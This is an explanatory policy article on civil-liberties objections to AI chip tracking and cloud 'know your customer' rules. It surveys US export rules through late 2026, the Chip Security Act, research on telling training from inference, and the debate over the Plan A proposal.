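# Civil-liberties objections to chip tracking and cloud customer verification for AI

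## What chip tracking and cloud customer verification are, and which rules exist

Chip tracking and customer verification are two ways governments monitor compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Chip tracking covers any method of checking where a chip is after its sale, including software that reports from the chip, a hardware feature, or an inspector who reads serial numbers on site. Customer verification requires a company to establish who its customer is and, often, who owns that customer. It is modeled on the "know your customer" (KYC) rules for banks, and lawyers use the abbreviation for both. In AI policy, this requirement falls mainly on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. US rules call that service "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS).

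The United States has the most detailed rules of this kind for AI chips, and most of them date from 2026. Privacy advocates, open-source developers and libertarians object that the rules lay the groundwork for general surveillance of computation. Defenders see them as ordinary paperwork for a few large firms. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the rules, such as whom they cover and who holds the data. Several of those facts changed in November and December 2026, so any statement about the law needs a date.

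### Why compute attracts regulators

Developers need data, software and computing power to build an AI model. Data and software cross borders in seconds and leave little trace, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical goods, and advanced AI chips are scarce. An advanced AI chip is a data-center processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia designs the majority of them, and AMD and a few large cloud companies supply most of the rest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A government that wants some control over AI therefore has only a few companies to regulate and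 a limited number of sites to watch.

Chips are also easy to count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, or 15,832 using the unrounded rate. BIS rates a whole data center by adding up the figures for its chips.

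TPP measures what hardware could do. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOPs used in a training run measures the run's size. The choice of unit matters for privacy because an official can work out TPP from a delivery note, but working out FLOPs requires some knowledge of how long and how hard a customer used the chips.

### Three aims

Monitoring of compute serves three purposes, which politicians often run together although each calls for different information.

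Nearly all the rules of 2026 are meant to enforce export controls. The United States bars or restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a release from the House select committee on China, described criminal charges from March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, and separate charges from November 2025 over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could also rent time on them in a Malaysian data center, and for years this looked legal. To close both gaps, officials need to know where a chip is and which company is behind the renter. They need a private customer's name only to rule out that the customer is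 renting for such a company.

The earlier aim, fighting cybercrime, has little to do with AI. Attackers rent ordinary servers under false names, use them for a break-in or a fraud, and drop them before investigators arrive. Investigators need the account holder's true identity. A rule with this aim can't exempt small customers, since a server that costs a few dollars a month is enough for an attack.

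Governments also want to know who is developing the most capable AI, so that a dangerous model does not surprise them. For this they need to know how large training runs are and which developers are behind them. Very few customers train at that scale, but someone has to look at how customers use their compute, which the other two purposes do not strictly require.

### Identity checks in the cloud: the order of 2021

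President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to combat cybercrime and foreign espionage. The order required the Commerce Department to write a rule under which US cloud providers would verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they keep it. Providers would have to store each customer's name, address, national identification number, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the IP addresses used to log in and the dates and times of those logins. These records would stay with the provider. The order also allowed Commerce to restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons or in particular foreign jurisdictions. Cloud providers have no duties under the order until Commerce issues the rule.

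In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule was still only a proposal on 20 January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the October 2023 Biden order on which the reporting requirement was based.

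In its published advice, BIS had long held that export rules do not apply to renting out compute, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not say whether renting counted. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS advised in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries is a "red flag", a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The same announcement set aside the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule from January 2025 that would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world.

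### The January 2026 conditions on chip sales to China

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China and, in exchange, began to collect information about cloud users. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse any license for such sales. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, meaning a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must meet a list of conditions to qualify for case-by-case review.

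Some of the conditions are trade policy. A seller's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped of that product to US customers, measured in total processing performance (TPP), and may not delay US orders. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

Other conditions concern remote users of the chips. The seller must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's customer-verification procedures from the buyer and give it to BIS, along with a list of intended remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will give trained model weights (the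 numbers that make up a finished model) to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. BIS reserves the right to check the information it receives "using any methods it deems appropriate".

The list of remote users is the strongest data demand in any US compute rule now in force, because applicants send the names directly to the government as a routine part of the application. The rule sets no minimum amount of compute for listing a user, and its wording is not limited to companies. Read literally, it requires listing a graduate student in Shanghai who rents one H200 for an afternoon, if the data center expects her as a customer.

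The practical reach is much smaller than the wording suggests. BIS expected about 100 additional license applications a year. In a report carried by *Business Standard* on 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland noted that Nvidia had told investors it no longer sold licensed H200 chips to China. Few such lists may exist. Everyone on them is, by definition, in one of eight countries or works for a company with a parent there. Customers of American or European cloud providers are not included.

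### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS announced its rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so it binds companies while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence". It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

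A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to any data center outside the United States if the seller knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute (roughly 750 H100s) to companies from restricted countries. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country in BIS's Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists 22 countries in that group, all under US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The threshold applies to the combined compute of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network. The rule leaves unclear whether compute provided to several unrelated Chinese customers is also added together, according to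 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

The duty continues after the sale. If a data center bought its chips lawfully and later rents too many of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs its own license even though the hardware has not moved. Whoever possesses the chips must obtain that license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that there is no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies. Operators that already supply a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must hold a license by 17 February 2027 to continue, and a pending application is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume".

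The duty to ask questions matters most for civil liberties. Suppose a server maker in Texas wants to sell to a data center in Norway. To show that it does not know of any forbidden use, the Texan firm must get information from the Norwegian one about how it screens its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. It must keep records of this and be able to produce them. If the data center refuses to answer or does not know, that is a red flag, and the law presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use unless the seller can resolve it. Even where no license is needed, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

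Only Chinese and other restricted companies count toward the 12 million TPP, but a provider cannot show that a customer falls outside that group without checking. The Norwegian data center therefore has a strong commercial reason to ask all its business customers who their owners are, including the great majority with no tie to China. It is unclear from the published summaries how thorough the check must be for a small or private customer.

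A license may also be necessary when the data center's direct customer is an acceptable company but trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides the restricted company with AI models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to rewrite their contracts to learn about their customers' own customers. Unlike an ownership check, this inquiry concerns what a customer does with the compute and for whom. The rule relies on contracts and questions to obtain this information and contains no instruction to inspect data or code.

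Private companies keep most of the resulting information. The data center keeps its customer files, and the chip seller keeps a record of the screening, which BIS can request. BIS routinely receives two sets of information. The first comes from a separate part of the rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from that requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports contain: the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports cover hardware shipments and generally don't include cloud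 customers.

The other flow comes from an exception that lets a data center supply restricted companies without a license if they use the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", the sort of software that shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Anyone who relies on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS, and so must tell the government what the computing is for.

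The rule governs exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover data centers inside the United States. It requires no federal identity check for people who rent compute from a US facility, whatever their nationality.

BIS also claims that part of the ban was already in force, because its October 2023 rule covered any restricted company that uses more than half of a data center's compute. BIS has invited firms that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for everything in the new rule.

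### The Chip Security Act

The House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025, would in its original form have required every advanced AI chip to have a location verification mechanism before export, within 180 days of enactment. Location verification is chip tracking that confirms whether a chip is in a permitted area, usually by timing signals between the chip and servers at known places. No signal can travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. License holders would have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

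Much of the later alarm comes from the original bill's second stage. Commerce was to spend a year studying further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computing a chip performs, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The study was to weigh the risk that these mechanisms would create new security vulnerabilities. If Commerce judged any of them appropriate, it had to make them compulsory within another two years. The bill's only privacy provision for this stage was an instruction to "prioritize confidentiality". Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip and require license holders to supply the information.

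The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Reports differ on what the amended bill requires. Asianet Newsable, citing the select committee's release, reported that it requires location verification. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that it does not force chipmakers to adopt location tracking or a remote shut-off, accepts existing business practices as security mechanisms, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of it to protect US competitiveness.

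The committee text supports the Korean account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a campaigner who wants a stricter law and disclaims any legal experience, quotes the text. It requires that a mechanism on or around each exported chip allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site count as such a mechanism, so the text makes verification compulsory without prescribing a method. Commerce could still insist on location signals, since Rehman reads the text as letting the department choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) likewise lists the options as inspections, company attestations or location pings.

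Two other changes weaken the duties. The first deadline moved from 180 days to one year, for both the mechanism and the reporting rule. Commerce "shall" impose any further mechanism it finds appropriate under the 2025 text, but only "may" do so under the 2026 text. The study behind that decision is now due two years after enactment, so by Rehman's count such features might arrive four years after the law, if at all. The revision kept the optional federal record of where each chip is and who uses it. Rehman regrets that the record is only optional, while a privacy advocate would object to having it at all.

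Both versions apply to chips that are being shipped to a foreign country or are already in one, so a chip that stays in the United States needs no mechanism.

The bill then gained a faster route to passage through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In November 2026 The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's version already included the measure, which the Trump administration had not endorsed. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put it in the final package, according to Eastland, whose anonymous sources described the changes to the text as minimal. She summarized the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which matches the March version. Meanwhile, Nvidia has begun on its own initiative to require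 tracking software of some foreign customers.

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Negotiators had not released the final text of the defense bill, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. Enactment is likely, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. With a one-year deadline, the first mandatory mechanisms would then come around the end of 2027. The same package also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely accessing chips in overseas data centers.

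### Other countries

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has rules that closely match those in the US. To identify who builds the most capable models, the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOPs to train. The Act does not require cloud providers to identify their customers or report on them. The United Kingdom has no similar notification requirement and no general requirement to verify cloud customers.

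China checks identities far more broadly. Under its real-name rules, which the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 extended nationwide, customers of Chinese cloud providers generally have to prove who they are with an identity document or a business license, whatever they plan to compute. Critics of US rules sometimes say those rules are leading toward a similar system. Malaysia, one of the five countries that BIS singled out, has a narrower approach and will require data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

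### The US rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it collects | Who holds the data | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | Name, address, identification number, payment and contact details, login addresses | Cloud provider | Binds no provider without a Commerce rule |
| Proposed cloud rule (January 2024) | The same customers, and foreign developers of large AI models | Identity records; reports on large training runs | Cloud provider; reports go to Commerce | Still a proposal when its AI-reporting basis fell in January 2025 |
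| Conditions on chip sales to China (January 2026) | Sellers of chips up to about H200 level, their buyers in China and Macau, and remote users tied to eight countries | Buyer's verification procedures, list of remote users, security measures, test results | BIS | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| Remote access rule: data centers (November 2026) | Chip sellers and data centers outside the United States | Customers' ownership, and whether they serve restricted companies; filings for recommender systems | Data center and seller, with BIS able to call for records; filings go to BIS | In force since 19 November 2026; existing suppliers need a license by 17 February 2027 |
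| Remote access rule: monthly reports (November 2026) | Suppliers of US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Parties, parents, destination, end users, product, TPP, quantity, date | BIS | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act (March 2026 text) | Advanced AI chips sent to or within foreign countries | Proof against diversion, by audit, attestation or location signal; reports of failed checks and tampering | Depends on the method; reports go to BIS, which may also keep a record of locations and users | Not law; cleared for the defense bill, final text unreleased |

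## The case for monitoring, and what a cloud provider can see without reading customer data

The researchers who first worked out a detailed scheme for customer verification wanted something narrower than the November 2026 rule. Cloud providers would check a handful of very large customers and mostly leave the rest alone. They also claimed that a provider can use its own billing records and machines to learn what a government needs to know about a large AI project, without opening the customer's files. Much of the defenders' answer to the charge of surveillance depends on that claim.

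### A size threshold instead of a ban

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* in 2023, when Chinese companies could still rent the American chips that export controls kept them from buying. A bill before Congress would have stopped such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because American cloud companies would lose business and partly because they thought rented chips were easier to control than sold ones. An exporter cannot take a chip back or decide what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can pool many small purchases into one large cluster. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, where the provider meters its use and can shut off access at any time.

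Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) made the same argument to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They asked it to deny large amounts of compute only to companies on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations that need a license for US technology, and to widen the restriction if a model proved dangerous. BIS eventually chose the remote access rule's broader headquarters test.

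Egan and Heim's own scheme starts with a threshold in FLOPs, which they proposed setting at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have reached only a few developers, all of whom could afford the paperwork. In the comment to BIS, they accepted the higher threshold in Biden's October 2023 executive order, 10^26 FLOPs, which was more computation than developers had yet used to train any model.

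The provider would keep a running total for each customer from the chip-hours it already meters for billing. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would give staff time to check the customer before it reached the threshold. A customer that reached it unchecked would lose access.

The check resembles what a bank does with a corporate client. The provider would collect the company's registration papers, its tax number and the names of its directors. It would also record the full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key staff and every beneficial owner (anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it). Egan and Heim expected companies to have this information ready, since the United States was about to make them report their owners to the Treasury. The Treasury dropped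 that requirement for domestic companies in March 2025, although companies still give much of the same information to their banks. The customer would also describe in general terms how it planned to use the compute, and the provider would watch for use that did not match that description.

Providers would keep these records themselves and report only customers who matched an official "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested criteria are fairly clear, such as being on a sanctions list or requesting far more compute than leading models normally need. Others are vague, such as "strong links to a country of concern", which could mean that a director is currently affiliated with a research institution there, or that large amounts of data flow to or from the country. A start-up with a director who also teaches at a Chinese university might be reported to the government without having broken any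 rule.

Very few people would face even this much. At the rates that Heim and Egan assume, a graduate student who rents eight H100s for a week uses about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. Doing so every week, she would take about a thousand years to reach 10^26. Heim and Egan also point to the small number of customers affected when they address the cost of checks. Banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they have to check every customer, while a cloud provider would check a few dozen at most.

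The proposal would also affect customers below the threshold to some extent. Egan and Heim suggested combining it with the identity checks of the 2021 executive order, so that providers would apply "light touch" verification to all customers and fully investigate only those above the threshold. In the BIS comment, they also asked Commerce to collect figures every six months on how much compute providers sell below the threshold in each region. These would be regional totals, not customer files. They also wanted providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold.

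Egan and Heim also wanted the government to adjust the threshold, raising it as society learned to manage the risks and lowering it if better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute. They expected the largest training runs to double in size every six to twelve months, which would make them 8 to 64 times as large after three years. A threshold left at the level of GPT-4 would soon cover many models well behind the leaders, but to raise it as the leaders advance, officials would have to keep giving up authority they already have.

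### What the provider already knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cloud providers could do this monitoring. It draws on six interviews with commercial providers and on the published privacy policies of large and small providers. It sorts the information available to a provider by how the provider obtains it and how easily a customer can falsify it.

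| Information | Examples | Does the provider already have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name, billing address, card details, login addresses and times, device, language | Yes | Often |
| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
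| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Contents | Code, training data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Heim and colleagues call a scheme unacceptable if it needs access to the code and data in the last row. Providers promise not to look at these unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues would use the other rows for two tasks they call compute accounting and workload classification.

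Compute accounting estimates the size of a job. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed a typical job achieves, and by the number of seconds the customer had the chips. The result is close to a ceiling for any single project, because customers leave some chips idle and divide the rest among several jobs. Providers can refine the estimate with power readings or counters on the chip that record how many instructions it executes.

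Workload classification identifies the type of job a customer ran. For AI, the most important distinction is between training, which creates a model, and inference, which runs a finished model to answer users' requests. A threshold on training works only if someone can tell the two apart.

Under the proposal, providers would keep most of this information to themselves. They would report to the government when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and would otherwise answer warrants and other legal demands as they do now. This does limit disclosure, but it doesn't establish Egan and Heim's claim, made in comparing the scheme with export bans, that there is no privacy trade-off. Login records that a company keeps for accurate billing would also be used to screen customers, because the company would have to search them for signs of foreign ties.

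### Two customers with the same bill

Suppose two companies each rent 48,000 H100s for 60 days. At $5 per chip-hour, a price that Heim and Egan used in 2023, each pays about $346 million. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, each company's 48,000 chips perform about 10^26 operations in that time. By operation count alone, both companies have reached the threshold, but the first is training a new model while the second is running a chatbot for millions of users.

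Both companies pay the same total, but their orders differ. The first company needs its chips in one place on a very fast network because they all work on a single model and constantly exchange results. The second can spread copies of its chatbot over several data centers, and each copy needs fast connections only within a small group of chips.

Once the machines are running, the chatbot company's traffic goes out to a huge number of internet addresses all day and drops at night, when its users are asleep. The training company loads its data at the start and then communicates little with the outside world for weeks. Inside its cluster, thousands of chips speed up and pause almost in step. At regular intervals, they all sum their corrections to the model, which produces a burst of traffic across the whole network.

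An engineer who saw these patterns could say with some confidence which company was training a large model, without reading any of its code. But she could not tell from them whether the model was a medical assistant or a tool for breaking into computers.

Amazon's cloud business and some of its competitors already look for signs that customers are mining cryptocurrency, which their terms of service restrict. They do this from the software layer beneath the customer's own programs. Heim and Egan cite this as a proof of principle, though they accept that finding large training runs would take different tools.

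### Where the inference is weak

The example is easy because both companies behave normally and each does one thing. In a 2024 review of the research, Heim and colleagues reported that automatic classifiers had identified which of ten types of AI model a job used with 95 percent accuracy, in tests on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. They doubted that commercial providers could expect the same, because researchers had mostly run the sample jobs themselves, with standard software on a few hardware set-ups, and real customers' jobs are much messier.

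They also thought that an error rate of 5 percent might be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a hypothetical provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs, a classifier that wrongly flags 5 percent of the others raises about 500 false alarms. If the provider first discards every job that is too small to matter, leaving 30 including the ten large runs, the classifier raises about one. Most of the protection for ordinary customers therefore comes from the size filter, so lowering the size threshold reduces privacy even if the classifier stays equally good.

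Some customers will try to hide what they are doing by altering how a job behaves or by dividing it among several providers, much as people split cash deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds. Each new generation of models has needed about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were set just above current models, a developer training a next-generation model would need more than ten large providers to stay under it, and would lose a good deal of efficiency.

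Ownership and financial ties are a more awkward problem. Google trains on its own machines, and at the time of the paper OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. A provider has little reason to report a partner whose success it profits from, and none to report itself. Cloud providers are therefore much more reliable sources of information about unknown customers than about the leading AI companies, which a government worried about dangerous models most needs to watch. The authors suggest outside inspections and whistleblower schemes for these cases.

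Training methods also change, as Heim and colleagues warned. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers, and the training process scores each one and then adjusts the model. A single training run therefore alternates between the two patterns in the example above.

Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who don't want to rely on a promise of privacy. It uses a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, to keep the provider from reading code and data while the job is running. Nvidia has offered it since the H100. The provider may also lose sight of much of what else happens inside the machine, but it still knows how many chips the customer has, for how long, how much power they draw and how much traffic goes in and out.

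Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware could help regulators by letting a customer prove one fact about a job, such as whether it used a certain set of training data, while keeping everything else hidden. In 2024 such proofs were still research projects. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that checks this detailed were not possible without direct access to the customer's code or data.

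### What the experiments of 2026 add

Newer experiments have made it look more likely that an outsider can tell training from inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on a single Nvidia H200, in which researchers used a current probe to record 930 five-second samples of the chip's power draw. The samples came from 17 open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

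The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Before testing the detector on each disguise, they gave it examples of only the other three. It still caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but less under the fourth. All the tests used one chip, while a commercial cluster has thousands.

The method is attractive for arms control because it needs no cooperation from whoever runs the chip. It measures power draw physically, so it doesn't rely on software readings, which can be faked, and customers can't opt out by encrypting their data. Physical measurements can also reveal more than the type of job. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites 2022 work in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the layout of the neural network running on it, which AI companies often treat as a trade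 secret. A rule that allowed such measurements would need to specify what the inspector may do with the recordings.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training* points out that many proposals for regulating compute assume someone can identify training. The paper uses 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs with no machine learning. Its method relies on readings that do not slow the chip down. A rival method it discusses, WAVE, identified inference jobs with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but collecting the data it needs added an overhead of at least 1,200 percent, which no paying customer would accept.

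*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes, more pessimistically, that today's chips provide few readings an outsider can trust, and that a well-funded operator can modify a chip or simulate one in software. It instead measures delays in computation and memory, and finds statistical signs of how heavily someone is using a chip. These signs are useful, but they don't identify the job. Work on the next step, checking a customer's declared workload against the electrical current its chips draw, was still under way in November 2026, when *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) appeared.

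### Counting compute and judging purpose

Better classifiers would not satisfy every technical critic. One specialist in AI workloads, who advised the US government on its chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to identify only the excessively dangerous uses of AI chips without intruding on nearly everyone else, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The specialist rejects the comparison with nuclear material. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track the fuel without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so separating good uses from bad ones means looking at the users. The specialist still accepts some export controls and some customer verification, but objects to heavy control over compute in general.

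Critics in online debates about AI policy add that defenders oversell the best-known design for checking training runs. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model while it trains. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched. In principle, this could show that a developer had kept to agreed limits without making its model public. Shavit presented the scheme as an outline that depended on several unsolved problems, and said it would have to change or promise less if they proved unsolvable. Citing it as proof that monitoring can preserve privacy therefore overstates his claim.

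Much of this disagreement goes away once counting compute is separated from telling training from inference. The defenders are right about counting compute. Providers have to do it to bill customers, it reveals little about a job's contents, and confidential computing doesn't prevent it. They are probably also right that providers can tell training from inference in large jobs run by customers with nothing to hide, and the 2026 experiments suggest that many attempts to disguise a job fail. Nobody has yet publicly shown that providers can do this on a commercial-scale cluster against a determined opponent.

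The specialist is right about judging purpose. Power use and traffic patterns don't show what a model will do once it exists, so the defenders use size as a rough stand-in for danger. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than any human can but took less than a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialized model of that size would also catch harmless ones. Heim and his coauthors conclude that compute rules suit risks from a few very large models, and they warn that intrusive rules could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

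Lawmakers sometimes write rules that depend on facts a provider can't see without reading customer data. A provider can apply the main test in the November 2026 rule using its own records and a questionnaire. But to apply the exception for recommender systems, someone has to establish that a model ranks posts rather than writes them, which invoices don't show. The provider must take the customer's word for it, rely on a contract or look more closely. Any rule that depends on a computation's purpose creates the same pressure to look more closely.

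International schemes would require even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs, track chips, check how they are used, and ban some AI research. Someone can support Egan and Heim's scheme without supporting this one, but people often treat the two as the same in public arguments about compute monitoring.

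### Plan A and the comparison with medicines

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI might go wrong, published Plan A. It set off the loudest argument of any proposal that year. Under Plan A, the United States and China would regulate AI jointly, with enough inspection that neither has to trust the other. According to a short news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan aims to track 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites, and the verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

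Several readers called this a global panopticon. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered them the same month in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. As he describes the plan, the factories that make AI chips, the companies that buy them and the data centers that house them would all register with the government and admit inspectors. Buyers would also need permission to resell the chips. Data centers that trained models would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

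Alexander distinguishes the direct cost of a regulation from the powers a state acquires to enforce it. He guesses that regulation would add a few percent to the price of chips, which falls by about 30 percent a year anyway for a given performance. People fear the enforcement, and he agrees that it can be terrible. The ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches, but police enforce that ban against millions of people with something small to hide. An H100 costs about $40,000 and sits in a data center, so inspectors would have no reason to visit anyone's home.

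Alexander's main comparison is with addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register with the US government and submit to inspection. Pharmacies must also guard their stock and record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. Alexander concedes that the forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages are maddening for doctors and patients, but he does not think the system has made the United States a dystopia. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile in how annoying its regulation is. This estimate loosely combines his own guess with those of a chip expert and an AI model.

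Alexander also accuses the critics of inconsistency. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and, he says, would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He is partly joking, since American banks don't routinely report small purchases, but they do keep the records, report large cash transactions and suspicious activity, and screen payments against sanctions lists. AI companies can already read what people type. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no such data. Alexander finds it strange that people who live with all this reserve the word "dystopia" for data center inspections.

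This is a persuasive reply to the claim that any registry of chips is a surveillance state. The plan he describes registers the owners of chips and data centers, nearly all of which are companies. The system for medicines is more intrusive in one respect, because it keeps records on individual patients, and what has happened to those records is part of the argument about whether monitoring spreads. The point about banks is weaker. It exposes an inconsistency in people who accept financial reporting but object to a chip registry, but many privacy advocates and libertarians object to both.

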